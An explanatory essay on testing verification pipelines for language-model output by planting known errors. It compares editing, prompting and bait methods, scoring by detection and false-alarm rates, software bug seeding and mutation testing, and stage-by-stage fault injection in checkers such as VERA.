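# Testing verification pipelines with responses that contain planted traps

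## How a checking pipeline is tested with planted errors

Language models write fluent text that is sometimes false. Organisations that want to use this text often run it through a verification pipeline, a sequence of checks that accepts or rejects a response, a citation, a paper or the record of an automated agent's actions. The pipeline also makes mistakes, and the errors it misses are hard to count because no check has flagged them. Testers therefore give it responses containing traps, which are planted errors whose location, type and correction they already know, and count how many it flags. The method comes from software testing and has no settled name. Researchers call it error seeding, fault injection, mutation testing or seeded-defect testing.

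When errors aren't known in advance, someone has to judge the pipeline's verdicts one at a time. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) audited a pipeline that answers questions about heart disease and checks the answers against European guidelines. Of the 606 claims the pipeline had flagged on first reading, counting repeats across runs, only 284 contradicted the guidelines. A physician then reviewed 100 claims the pipeline had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five wrong. These were natural errors, meaning that nobody had asked the model to make them or edited them in. Such an audit is close to real use, but it is slow and gives little information about the thousands of accepted claims that nobody read.

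### One false claim on its way through the pipeline

Two of those five errors were the same mistake in different answers. Both gave the threshold for an atrial high-rate episode, a burst of fast heart rhythm, as 175 beats per minute, while the guideline sets it at 170. The pipeline extracted the claim, looked up evidence and marked the claim as supported. Adding steps to a pipeline gives it more chances to catch such an error, but also adds steps where the claim can be lost.

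The first stage is claim extraction, which splits a response into single statements for later stages to check. Any statement it leaves out goes unchecked. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a system for scoring the accuracy of long answers, missed claims in about 29% of the cases people evaluated. In half of the cases with missing claims, it had taken claims only from the last few sentences, so it would have missed a wrong threshold near the top. Extraction can also damage a claim by dropping context that its meaning depends on; *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) measures how far such losses alter the verdict. The cardiology pipeline also labels each claim as a guideline fact or a statement about the patient, and it checks only the guideline facts. If an answer had said that this patient's rate of 172 fell below the threshold, the wrong number could have gone unchecked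 because the claim was labeled as a statement about the patient.

The cardiology pipeline next retrieves evidence for each guideline claim by fetching the five passages closest to it on a numerical measure of similarity. If the row with the figure 170 is not among them, the verifier should answer "unverifiable", and the pipeline lets unverifiable claims stand. The pipeline in *HalluHard* (2026), a test of false statements in long conversations, treats missing evidence more strictly. It searches up to five times and sets unresolved claims aside for separate handling. Retrieval may be at fault even when a wrong verdict looks like a failure of judgement. *PlaylistEval* (2026), which concerns models that judge answers about very long video collections, traced 100 wrong verdicts to their causes. In about 61 of them, the judge had never received the deciding evidence.

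Rule-based checks apply fixed conditions. *VERITYGATE* (2026) describes several: the cited evidence must exist, the named entity must be on an allowed list, and a claim of a given type must cite the type of evidence that its rule requires. A claim with a false threshold passes all of these checks if it has a genuine citation to the right section. Masimov and colleagues estimate that comparing the numbers and the strength of recommendation in a claim with those in the retrieved text would have stopped four of the five accepted errors.

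The language-model judge, a model instructed to assess another model's output, then compares the claim with the evidence. With 175 in one and 170 in the other, it may treat the close match as support. Judges seem to err more often by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, wrongly accepted answers made up 60 to 65% of the three best judges' mistakes. Chance also affects which errors a run catches. A single run of the cardiology pipeline flagged between 35.6% and 41.2% of the 59 distinct errors that the audit confirmed, while three runs together flagged 71% to 80%.

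Human reviewers see the text only after it has passed every automated check, and people tend to defer to automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system when the correction took extra effort. Reviewers are most likely to miss plausible errors. In Takano's *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026), a reviewer checked rewritten résumés against a list of each candidate's true claims and removed every invented identity but only 54.5% of the unsupported new claims. A threshold that is wrong by five beats is more like those new claims than like an invented name.

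### Three ways to obtain trap-laden responses

The most controlled method is to edit a correct response. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, started from records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system, kept those that passed two separate checks, and changed one thing in a copy of each, such as multiplying a dose by ten. If the agent's final answer mentioned the dose, Ghafouri changed it there too, so that the record did not contradict itself. The tester then knows what is wrong and has the original for comparison. A program can also confirm that the edit took place. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, set out to alter a numeral in each of 50 sentences, deliberately made the alteration fail in 20 of them, and found all 20 failures by comparing the text before and after. It remains uncertain whether models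 make errors of this kind, and whether the edit has left an insertion cue, a trace such as a change of style that lets a checker detect the trap without examining the content.

Testers can instead instruct a model to write the flawed response. This scales easily and yields errors in fluent prose. Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Evian*, produced 250,000 flawed descriptions of images in three steps. A model analysed the original description for factual knowledge and reasoning, the program chose a suitable error category, and the model rewrote the description with an error of that kind. The tester is less certain about what the model did, because it may ignore the instruction or change more than it was asked to. The choice of clean samples for comparison also matters. The 50,000 clean samples in *Evian* had passed a quality filter, whereas the flawed ones came from a random draw, so a checker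 could separate the two groups partly by their general quality.

Ballı asked models for false answers in Turkish, but a setting meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts cut one model's answers to a few words. One judge then scored 32 percentage points lower in Turkish than in English. The gap held when the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and it disappeared once he corrected the setting. He found the fault by reading the answers, after statistical checks had missed it. He advises testers to read fifteen to twenty raw items from each generating condition before calculating anything.

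The third method is to put bait in the input that invites a model to make an error itself. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) took questions with source passages and changed one fact wherever it appeared in the passages. In one case, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games became 35%. Models answered from the altered passages, and judges checked the answers against the originals. Takano's bait was a requirement in a job description that the candidate's résumé did not support. With bait, the model writes the error in its own words and fits it into its own argument, which an editor can hardly imitate. But the model may not make the error. In Takano's unprotected pipeline, it claimed the unsupported qualification in 47% of the measurable cases, and each of the three models in *Eval-Pair Matrix* simply followed the altered passages in about half of its answers. Someone must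 therefore read each response to check whether it contains the intended error, and the model may have made other mistakes too.

*Mycelium* (2026), a study of tests for false model output, similarly distinguishes errors that testers create directly from genuine model errors that they provoke by arranging the conditions. It cautions that results on the first kind may not carry over to actual use. I would not rank the methods for that reason alone, since a provoked error with a doubtful label is a poor substitute for a directly created one with a certain label.

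Whatever the method, testers do well to use responses from several models, because models fail in different ways. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Grok refused to answer or called the evidence insufficient in 24.7% of cases, compared with 5.4% for GPT, and all three judges had the most trouble with Grok's answers. A judge might also be more lenient towards text from its own model. Selvam and Ghosh had three models judge their own and one another's answers, and found almost no such leniency towards the planted errors, with a difference of half a percentage point. A checker may also learn the habits of the one model that wrote the traps. *HalluPeer* (2026), a test built on false statements in peer reviews, trained detectors on one model's traps and tested them on traps from two others. The scores changed little.

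### The test, step by step

Testers begin by choosing error types, preferably from a record of actual failures. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), on models that explain security flaws in software, sorts failures into eight classes and uses thirteen editing operations to produce them. There are more operations than classes because one class can arise in several ways. For example, a mistake about which variables matter may mean a missing variable or an invented one, and a checker that detects the missing variable can overlook the invented one.

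They then plant the traps, usually one to a response, so that a flag has only one intended cause. After that they confirm that each trap really is an error. Some edits turn out to be harmless, and others leave the correct value standing elsewhere in the text. Selvam and Ghosh required every altered fact to pass five tests:

- the replacement is of the right grammatical and factual type;
- the change alters the answer to the question;
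- all the rewritten passages agree with one another;
- no trace of the original value remains;
- the original passages contradict the new claim.

Of 300 alterations, 275 passed. A planted medical error should also be clinically significant. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used a model to check whether each planted error could plausibly change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and also used programmed checks and a review by clinicians.

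The next step is to mix in clean controls, which are responses without a trap. The best control is the same response before the edit, because the trap is then the only difference. Ghafouri added 60 harmless edits, such as a reordered field or a trailing zero, to see whether judges objected to any change at all. Some tests omit controls. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system caught 71, but the study did not measure how many false positives came with those catches.

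A control also needs checking, because an answer that avoids the bait can contain other errors. Selvam and Ghosh at first counted every flag on such an answer as false. A human reviewer looked at 25 of these flags and confirmed none as false alarms. Twenty-two pointed to some other real error, two came from wrong labels and one was unclear.

Before the run, testers hide the labels from the checker. The judges in *Eval-Pair Matrix* saw the question, the answer and the original passages, but no information about the alteration. Testers also present the two members of a pair separately, since a checker that sees both can find the trap by comparing them. They then run every response through the pipeline under the same settings, ideally more than once, and compare the verdicts with the labels.

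### Scoring the verdicts

Suppose a tester runs 40 trap-laden responses and the 40 clean originals through a pipeline, with these invented results:

| Pipeline's verdict | Trap-laden responses | Clean controls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 30 | 6 |
| Accepted | 10 | 34 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

The detection rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of traps that the pipeline flags, here 30/40, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of clean controls that it flags, here 6/40, or 15%. Both are estimates from a small sample, and neither measures how common errors are in ordinary use.

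A checker that rejects everything would have a perfect detection rate because it would flag all 40 traps, but it would also flag all 40 controls. This failure is visible in the second column of the table but not in some popular summary scores. F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, is 0.79 for the pipeline in the table and only modestly lower, at 0.67, for the useless checker that rejects everything.

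Real models come close to this extreme. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 models on medical notes, each in a flawed and a correct version. One small model, Gemma 3-4B, flagged 94.2% of the flawed notes and cleared only 7.2% of the correct ones. Instructions can also make a judge flag more items, whether or not they are flawed. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), telling a judge to look specifically for missing premises, rather than giving it a list of error types, raised its detection of omissions by 11 points and its false alarms on clean items from 20% to 50%.

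Pairs allow a stricter score. In the invented test, the pipeline might flag only the trap-laden version in 25 pairs, only the clean version in one, both in five and neither in nine. Ghafouri's paired discrimination is the first count minus the second, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (25 − 1)/40, or 60%. This equals the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, so it is zero for a checker that rejects everything. Zhang and Beheshti count only the pairs in which both verdicts are right, here 25/40, or 62.5%. Coin-flipping would give 25% on average, and 13 of their 15 models scored below that.

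A pipeline can correctly reject a response for the wrong reason. It may reject the heart-rhythm answer because it wrongly flags a harmless sentence about medication, and this would still count as a catch in the table. Localization requires the checker to name the planted error itself. If it did so for 21 of the 30 flagged traps, it rejected 75% of all responses with traps and localized the error in 52.5%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a wider gap for models that monitor step-by-step reasoning. On 107 flawed solutions, they flagged a particular step in about 62% of readings, but the true first error in only 26%. Tests with human checkers can apply the same standard. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), participants had to find the error and then choose its type from five options, including three decoys, which helps distinguish people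 who found the error from those who only suspected one.

However, localization does not replace the clean control, because a model can cite the sentence with the planted error and still flag the note in which that sentence is correct. Zhang and Beheshti examined the pairs in one English test set where a model had flagged both versions of a note. In 70% of these pairs, on average, the model had cited the sentence with the planted error when it read the flawed version.

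## Seeded bugs in software and the estimate of what remains

Since the early 1970s, software engineers have planted bugs in programs to estimate how many natural bugs their tests miss. The same method can be applied to a verification pipeline. If the pipeline catches 75% of planted errors, and we assume it also catches 75% of natural errors, then it has missed about one natural error for every three it has caught. Software engineers have learned from experience when this assumption fails.

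Harlan Mills of IBM proposed bug seeding in 1972, in *On the Statistical Validation of Computer Programs*. Someone adds known bugs to a program, testers look for bugs without knowing where the planted ones are, and the share of planted bugs they find is used to estimate how many of the original bugs remain. Gerald Weinberg had already suggested planting bugs in *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, but as a way to train and motivate programmers. He borrowed the idea from radar surveillance systems, which showed operators artificial aircraft to keep them alert through long watches. Weinberg conceded that nobody could imitate a real bug as well as a radar system could imitate an aircraft, and most of the later problems with Mills's method come from this difference between planted and real bugs.

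### Calculating the number of hidden bugs

Let S be the number of planted bugs and s the number of them that testers find. Let N be the unknown number of natural bugs in the program and n the number of those that testers find. Mills's method assumes that testers find the same share of both kinds:

n / N = s / S

Solving for the unknown total gives:

N = (S / s) × n

*Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (McConnell, 1997) applies the formula to an imaginary program. Its developers plant 50 bugs, and late in testing the testers have reported 31 of these along with 600 natural bugs. They have found 62% of the planted bugs, so the 600 should be about 62% of the natural ones. The estimate is (50/31) × 600, or about 968 natural bugs, of which about 368 are still hidden.

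McConnell also recommends planting the bugs before testing begins and covering all the program's functions and every degree of severity, from crashes to cosmetic faults. He advises making each bug one or two added lines, because teams sometimes forget to remove planted bugs or introduce new ones while removing them. This makes removal safe but limits what testers can plant, since a natural bug may be a missing step or a badly chosen algorithm, and neither is easy to produce by adding a line.

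The formula also needs a count of confirmed natural bugs. Software testers can usually reproduce a failure and trace it to its cause, whereas a flag from a language-model pipeline may be a false alarm. In the cardiology audit by Masimov and colleagues, fewer than half of the flags were correct, so putting them all into Mills's formula would more than double the estimate.

### Chance, and bugs that are not equally easy to find

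Even if the assumption holds, finding 31 of the 50 planted bugs is partly luck. Duran and Wiorkowski's *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (1981) showed how to put confidence limits around Mills's estimate. The calculation treats the 631 bugs found as a random draw from all the planted and natural bugs in the program. For each possible total, the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, gives the probability of finding a particular number of planted bugs among the 631. The limits exclude totals that would make a result as extreme as 31 very unlikely. For McConnell's example, the 95% limits are roughly 790 and 1,280 natural bugs, which leaves 190 to 680 still to be found.

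These limits matter most when a team is deciding whether to stop testing. Isoda (1995), in *A criticism on the capture-and-recapture method for software reliability assurance*, complains that most of the literature gives a single estimate and ignores its error, although stopping requires confidence that few bugs remain. If the testers had found all 50 planted bugs and the same 600 natural ones, Mills's formula would give an estimate of zero hidden bugs, but a one-sided 95% limit would still allow for 38.

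Planting more bugs would narrow the limits, but it would not show whether planted and natural bugs are equally easy to find, as the estimate assumes. Suppose a planted bug in McConnell's program is twice as likely to be found as a natural one. Testers who found 62% of the planted bugs would then have found only 31% of the natural ones, so the total would be 600/0.31, or about 1,935, with 1,335 still hidden. That total is far above the upper 95% limit. If natural bugs were one and a half times as easy to find as planted ones, the testers would already have found 93% of them, and only about 45 would remain. The testers could not distinguish either case from the one where both kinds are equally easy to find, because in all three they would have found 31 planted bugs and 600 natural ones.

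Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999), in *Estimating the Number of Faults*, explicitly assume that every fault is equally likely to be detected. Where this is doubtful, they suggest sorting the faults into more uniform groups, which resembles reweighting a pipeline's detection rate by error type. They also note that workable estimators exist if planted faults are easier or harder to detect than natural ones by a known, constant ratio. But to learn this ratio, testers need to know of natural bugs they missed, for example from users' reports after release.

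The problem is worst at the end of testing, when the estimate would be most useful. Isoda concludes that seeding doesn't suit the final phase, because making enough bugs equivalent to those that remain is very difficult. By then testers have removed the bugs that were easy to find, and the ones left are those that every earlier test missed. Newly planted bugs have not gone through this selection. The same applies to a human reviewer at the end of a verification pipeline, who should see only errors that the automated checks let through. If testers give the reviewer traps that those checks would have stopped, the reviewer will probably perform better in the test than in real use.

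Lloyd and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing how much precision testers gain for their effort. When testers have found only a small part of the faults, planting a few more makes the estimate far more precise. Once they have found about two thirds, planting brings no further gain, because the extra precision only just makes up for the effort of detecting the planted faults. This result assumes that every detection takes the same effort, which Lloyd and colleagues admit may not be reasonable. It also assumes that planted and real faults are equally easy to detect, so it is a second reason against late seeding that would hold even if testers could make perfect imitations.

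### Estimating hidden bugs without planting any

Testers can avoid planting imitation bugs by having two groups search the same program and comparing what they find. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many of a second catch carry a mark. In software, the bugs found by the first group take the place of the marked animals.

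In McConnell's imaginary program, one group reports 400 bugs, the other reports 350, and 150 appear in both lists. The first group therefore found 150 of the second group's 350 bugs, or about 43%. If it found the same share of all bugs, the total is 400 × 350 / 150, or about 933. The two groups together have reported 600 different bugs, so about 333 remain undiscovered.

All of these bugs are natural, so their realism is not a concern. But the calculation still assumes that the groups work independently and that all bugs are equally easy to find. If some are obvious, both groups find them and the overlap grows. If 250 bugs had appeared in both lists instead of 150, the estimate would have dropped to 560, of which 500 are already known. A large overlap can mean that few bugs remain or that both groups are good at finding the same ones.

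Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested several versions of the method on real inspections of requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. The authors recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. They also tried to correct the estimates using the size of the estimation errors in other inspections, but found theoretical limits to this approach, which their data confirmed.

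Several runs of a pipeline could replace the inspectors, but runs that use the same language-model judge are hardly independent. An error that the judge tends to accept will be missing from most of the lists, so the estimate of remaining errors will probably be too low. Planted errors have an advantage here because testers know they exist even when every run misses them.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a program's tests detect bugs, rather than estimating how many hidden bugs remain. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every mutant. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them gives a different result on it than on the original program; otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, and it corresponds to the detection rate of a verification pipeline.

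A function that finds the larger of two numbers might return a if a > b and b otherwise. Suppose its only test sets a = 1 and b = 2 and expects 2. A mutant that replaces > with < returns 1 and fails the test. Another mutant always returns b, so it returns 2 and survives. A programmer who sees this knows to add a test with the larger number first.

A third mutant replaces > with ≥. This can change which number the function returns only when the two are equal, so the result is always the same and no test can kill the mutant. Such equivalent mutants lower the score even when the tests are perfect, just as a harmless edit counted as a trap would lower a pipeline's detection rate. No program can identify all of them, so researchers inspect mutants by hand, treat those that survive a very large set of tests as equivalent, or assume there are too few equivalent mutants to matter.

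The tool applies fixed rules, called mutation operators, such as replacing one comparison sign with another or deleting a statement. Because the rules are fixed, the procedure takes little effort and is repeatable, and researchers have since adapted it to test language-model judges. Several large experiments have tried to determine whether a good mutation score means that the tests will catch real bugs.

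### Mutants compared with real faults

In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) used eight C programs. One, Space, came from the European Space Agency and had 38 real faults that developers had found during testing and use. The other seven were small programs in which ten people had planted faults by hand, making them as realistic as they could. For each program, the researchers drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests from a large pool and measured what share of the mutants and of the faults each set detected.

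In the program Space, the test sets detected an average of 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults. In the other programs, their detection rate was 6 to 34 percentage points lower for hand-planted faults than for mutants. The paper concludes that mutants represent real faults well and that hand-planted faults are too hard to find. Part of the reason is that the original researchers threw out about 38% of the suggested faults because at least 350 tests detected them, and a further 18% because they were too hard to detect. A tester who discards traps that seem too obvious can likewise end up with a detection rate that is too low.

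The evidence that mutants resemble real faults is more limited, since it comes from a single program, Space. Although the averages were close, individual test sets detected between 65% and 82% of the mutants and between 53% and 97% of the real faults. Some of this spread is expected with only 38 faults, but it means that the close averages don't show that a mutation score predicts how well a particular test set will do. Namin and Kakarla later repeated the study on Space with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation.

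Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used a much larger sample of 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests with and without the one that exposed it. If some mutants resemble the fault, adding that test should kill mutants that the other tests missed. It did so for 73% of the faults.

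Some of these extra kills came from running new code. Among added tests that reached lines no other test had run, 94% killed further mutants. Among those that reached no new lines, the figure was 59%, and on average they killed only two more mutants each.

The researchers examined each of the remaining 95 faults (27%) and judged that better or additional mutation operators could have imitated 32 of them. For the other 63, about 17% of all the faults, they saw no suitable operator. In 37 of these cases the algorithm itself was wrong and the developers had to rewrite or modify it. Another fault was in a line that tested whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them and checking whether the product was zero. Because computer arithmetic has a limited range, the product can come out as zero when neither number is. A tool that makes small changes to correct code is unlikely to produce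 such a mistake, so a perfect mutation score would not show whether the tests could catch it.

Just and colleagues also found that test suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect real faults, even after they controlled for code coverage. But they did not control for the number of tests. Larger suites kill more mutants and find more faults because they contain more tests, so mutation scores and fault detection can rise together even if they are only weakly related.

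Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, removed this effect by comparing test sets of equal size. They used 231 of the same Java faults and 68 faults from C programs. When set size varied, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection lay between 0.35 and 0.75. With size held constant, they fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

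Mutation scores still had some practical value. The researchers compared the top-scoring tenth of test sets with random sets of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top sets improved fault detection by an average of 11% for the Java faults and 46% for the C faults. They showed no significant improvement for 40% of the Java faults and 13% of the C faults. A high mutation score can therefore be a useful goal when improving a set of tests, but a modest difference between two scores is weak evidence that one set will find more real bugs.

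To find out why the correlations were so weak, Papadakis and colleagues compared mutants and faults by the tests that fail on each. They used the Ochiai coefficient, which is the number of tests that fail on both divided by the square root of the product of the numbers that fail on each. If a bug makes four tests fail, a mutant makes nine fail, and three tests fail on both, the coefficient is 3/√(4 × 9), or 0.5. For half of the faults, at least one mutant had a coefficient of 0.9 or more. But such close matches made up less than 1% of all the mutants, so they had little effect on the overall score.

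Language models can now write mutants that look more like real bugs. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave a model examples from a collection of 130,000 real bugs, choosing those whose code resembled the code to be mutated. They also trained models on mutants that had behaved like real bugs in earlier work. In one case the model was given a bug in which a programmer had confused rows with columns, and it introduced the same confusion into a different program. On 1,991 real Java bugs, the method achieved a real-bug detection rate of 92.6%, which measures whether the tests that expose a real bug also kill the mutants made for it. Two earlier language-model methods reached 57.9% and 32.0%. The average Ochiai coefficient, which measures how closely a mutant's behavior matches the real bug's, rose only to 0.38, so the typical mutant still behaved quite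 differently from its bug.

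## Faults aimed at each stage of a checker

A pipeline's overall detection rate doesn't show which stage caught each trap. If fixed rules reject most of the planted errors, the language-model judge that runs after them may add almost nothing, and the overall rate would not show this. Testers can measure a single stage by planting a fault that it should catch and recording its verdict separately, which applies mutation testing to the stages of a checker. This works best when every claim in a response has a fixed place, so that an edit can break one claim without affecting the others.

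### A record built to be checked

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* describes VERA, a system that checks how language models explain security flaws in C and C++ programs. In the paper's example, an outdated comment suggests that the function `cache_remove` releases an entry's memory, although it only removes the entry from an index. The program releases the memory a few lines later and then reads the entry's name from it, a flaw called use-after-free. A model relied on the comment and reported a use-after-free at an earlier, harmless line. Its verdict was correct, but a programmer who followed its explanation would fix the wrong line. The comment also misled a language-model judge that reviewed the explanation.

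VERA makes such mistakes easier to find by requiring a structured record in place of free prose. The record has four parts:

- the variables and memory operations that matter, including different names for the same memory;
- a trace of how each operation changes a variable's state, for example from allocated to freed, along each path through the code;
- a finding for each type of flaw;
- the final verdict.

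In the example, the model has to enter `cache_remove` as an operation that frees the memory. VERA can then search the code for this release and find that it isn't there.

Eight stages check the record, and the researchers wrote at least one editing operator for each:

| Stage | Method | What it looks for | Example of a planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Rules | Variables or operations missing from the record or absent from the code | Add a variable that does not exist |
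| Assumptions | Language model | Claims that nothing in the code supports | Insert an unsupported claim |
| Path labels | Rules | Steps on a path that the record never declared | Assign a step to an undeclared path |
| Unreachable code | Rules | Evidence from code that can never run | Enclose the evidence in such code |
| Trace coverage | Rules | Listed operations that the trace leaves out | Delete a step |
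| State changes | Rules | Changes that do not fit the operation or come in the wrong order | Reverse the order of changes |
| Aliases | Language model | Two names for the same memory with different states | Delete the steps that link the names |
| Verdict | Both | A verdict that contradicts the findings | Reverse the verdict |

An editing program has no clear place to make such changes in free prose, but it can delete one step from a structured record, so that the resulting flaw is known exactly. The researchers made 2,768 damaged records this way, covering five types of flaw.

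### Scoring one stage at a time

A stage's recall is the share of the faults aimed at it that it flags. Its off-target false alarm rate is the share of faults aimed at other stages that it flags. For example, if a tester deletes a step from the trace, the trace stage should flag the record, not the verdict stage. A pipeline that rejects the record only at the verdict stage gets no credit, so this scoring tests fault localization.

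The researchers compared VERA with a judge that audits the same records for the same eight kinds of mistake but uses a language model at every stage. They ran this judge with three models. The table covers the six stages where VERA relies mainly on rules. Each cell gives recall, then off-target false alarms, both in percent and as ranges across the five types of flaw.

| Stage | VERA | Judge with GPT-4.1 | Judge with DeepSeek-V3 | Judge with Mistral Large |
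|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Scope | 53–68 / 0 | 53–75 / 3–15 | 69–79 / 17–30 | 98–100 / 0–2 |
| Path labels | 100 / 0 | 68–75 / 0–3 | 42–64 / 6–16 | 99–100 / 9–26 |
| Unreachable code | 44–91 / 0 | 20–35 / 0 | 22–55 / 1–5 | 100 / 15–22 |
| Trace coverage | 59–71 / 0 | 10–44 / 2–11 | 63–79 / 19–35 | 94–100 / 0–1 |
| State changes | 100 / 1–5 | 0–50 / 5–16 | 62–91 / 12–38 | 100 / 0–1 |
| Verdict | 100 / 0–2 | 86–100 / 0 | 75–94 / 4–10 | 89–100 / 14–19 |

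The paper concludes that VERA equals or beats the judge at all these stages, and it attributes Mistral's high recall to excessive flagging. That explanation fits the stages for path labels, unreachable code and verdicts, where up to 26% of Mistral's off-target verdicts were false alarms. It doesn't fit the stages for scope and trace coverage, where Mistral caught nearly every fault with at most 2% false alarms, while VERA missed between 29% and 47% of faults. The paper's text also gives a recall of 91.5% for VERA's trace stage, which can't be an average of its results by type of flaw, because those range from 59% to 71%.

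VERA's low recall on scope is partly deliberate. To keep false alarms down, its rules count only explicit calls to known memory functions and issue only a warning for less obvious operations. Which model ran the judge made at least as much difference as whether the checker used rules or a model. With the same instructions, the judge caught every fault in the state changes of use-after-free records when it ran on Mistral and none when it ran on GPT-4.1.

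The results for the two stages that VERA leaves to a language model show the same pattern. VERA caught 20 to 47% of the unsupported assumptions with GPT-4.1 and 90 to 100% with Mistral, where the false alarm rate was 12% or less. The all-model judge had similar scores, which is expected because both systems send much the same question to the same model.

The comparison of false alarms favours VERA in one respect, because the researchers damaged only records that VERA had already passed with no errors or, failing that, with only minor ones. VERA's rules give the same answer every time, so they had little left to flag in the unedited parts. The researchers excluded errors already present in a record but do not explain how they identified them. An off-target flag can also be justified, since deleting an operation from the list of relevant operations may leave the trace referring to something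 the record no longer declares. Some of the judge's alarms were plainly false, however. On one undamaged record, the judge with GPT-4.1 reported a state change that appears in neither the record nor the code.

All the planted faults were in records from Anthropic's Sonnet 5, because its records were the most complete. Results for other models could differ. When VERA audited undamaged records from six models, the path stage flagged 13% of Qwen's and 34% of Gemma's, while the state-change stage flagged 47% of Qwen's and 23% of Gemma's.

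The paper's headline figure, that a judge reading free prose missed 87% of the reasoning errors that VERA exposed, also comes from undamaged records. This is the share of records with a rule-based VERA flag that such a judge accepted, so the calculation assumes that every such flag was correct. Some clearly were. In one record, a pointer was null and the next step used it, yet the model found no null-pointer flaw and the judge called the analysis correct.

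### Perfect scores and the choice of faults

VERA's perfect recall on path labels is less surprising given that two of the three operators aimed at this stage insert an undeclared path. As the paper describes it, the stage checks that the record has declared every path mentioned in the trace, so it tests directly for that fault. The third operator makes the condition for taking a path vague, and the paper doesn't explain how a check of labels would catch that. It also doesn't report results for each operator separately.

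The difference matters because vague conditions seem to be far more common. To compare their operators with natural errors, the researchers had three language models list the flaws they found in 3,000 undamaged records. The models produced 41,365 error labels, and about nine in ten of the path labels were for vague conditions. Nearly half of all the labels concerned scope or trace coverage, where VERA's recall was between 53% and 71%. Fewer than 1% concerned unreachable code. No human confirmed these labels, so the proportions are rough, but they suggest that VERA's perfect scores at some stages are weak evidence of how it would perform on the errors it would meet most often.

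The researchers acknowledge that their operators might suit their own rules, but reply that nearly all the labels fit their eight categories. This shows that the planted faults belong to realistic types, but a test can cover every type and still contain mostly easy examples of each.

The same problem is more pronounced in a test of checks for clinical papers. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (Nam, Jeong and Kim, 2026) presents a toolkit that writes medical research papers with language models, runs a check, or gate, after each step, and stops if a gate fails. Its 21 rule-based checks test, for example, whether patient numbers add up, whether every citation appears in the reference list, and whether the conclusion claims more than the study design allows.

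Each test of the gates planted one defect in a temporary copy of a paper and then ran the check designed for that defect. The tests used three papers that the toolkit had produced from public data, and a small artificial text for some citation defects. The checks caught all 27 defects and raised none of the corresponding alarms on the clean versions. A language model given one general instruction to list every problem found 11 of the defects.

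Nam and colleagues built the checks around errors that had recurred in earlier medical writing projects, then planted examples of those same errors in the test. They describe the result as a "regression-style challenge suite". In software, a regression test confirms that something that used to work still does. A perfect score here similarly confirms that each check fires on the pattern it was written to find. The score cannot be used to estimate what share of errors in ordinary papers the checks would catch, because an error that nobody anticipated has no check and does not appear in the test. Nam and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also disclose that Nam founded the organisation that releases the toolkit, and they leave the assessment of its papers to a separate blinded study.

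The number 27 also makes the test look broader than it was, because the defects came from 17 editing operations, several of which the authors applied to all three papers. The authors did not run two more operations, which needed a live database lookup. One inserts an invented identifier for a cited article, and the other inserts a wrong list of authors. The paper names fabricated citations among the main dangers that justify building the gates.

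The language model found 11 of the 27 defects. It read only the text of each paper, while five defects were in analysis scripts and two were in the reference file. It found one of those seven, a missing seed for the random numbers. Another nine defects broke style conventions, such as a limit on em dashes, which a general reviewer has little reason to report as errors. The model found one of these. It found nine of the remaining 11, including a conclusion about patients' future health drawn from a study that had observed them only once.

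Rules are therefore useful for checking files that a reviewer of the prose never opens. The test gives little reason to prefer rules for errors in material that both check, since the results there differed by two defects out of 11 in one run of one model.

The absence of false alarms in the test is also a narrow result, because for each defect the authors counted only whether its own check raised that particular alarm on the clean version. In ordinary operation, the gates did raise false alarms. One reported a problem with confounding, the influence of outside factors on a result, because it expected a table arranged by exposure and the paper had arranged it by outcome. When the authors ran the toolkit on their own article, the check for overreaching conclusions flagged the article because it discussed such conclusions.

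### The same evidence for rules and judges

A comparison is fairer when each checker gets the same material. He, Liu and Chen (2026) did this in *From Prose to Properties* with ARATest, a tool that turns a claim in a research paper into an explicit test. For a claim that one method beats another on four datasets, the test specifies which table cells to compare, which datasets the claim covers and how to handle rounding. A program then makes the comparisons.

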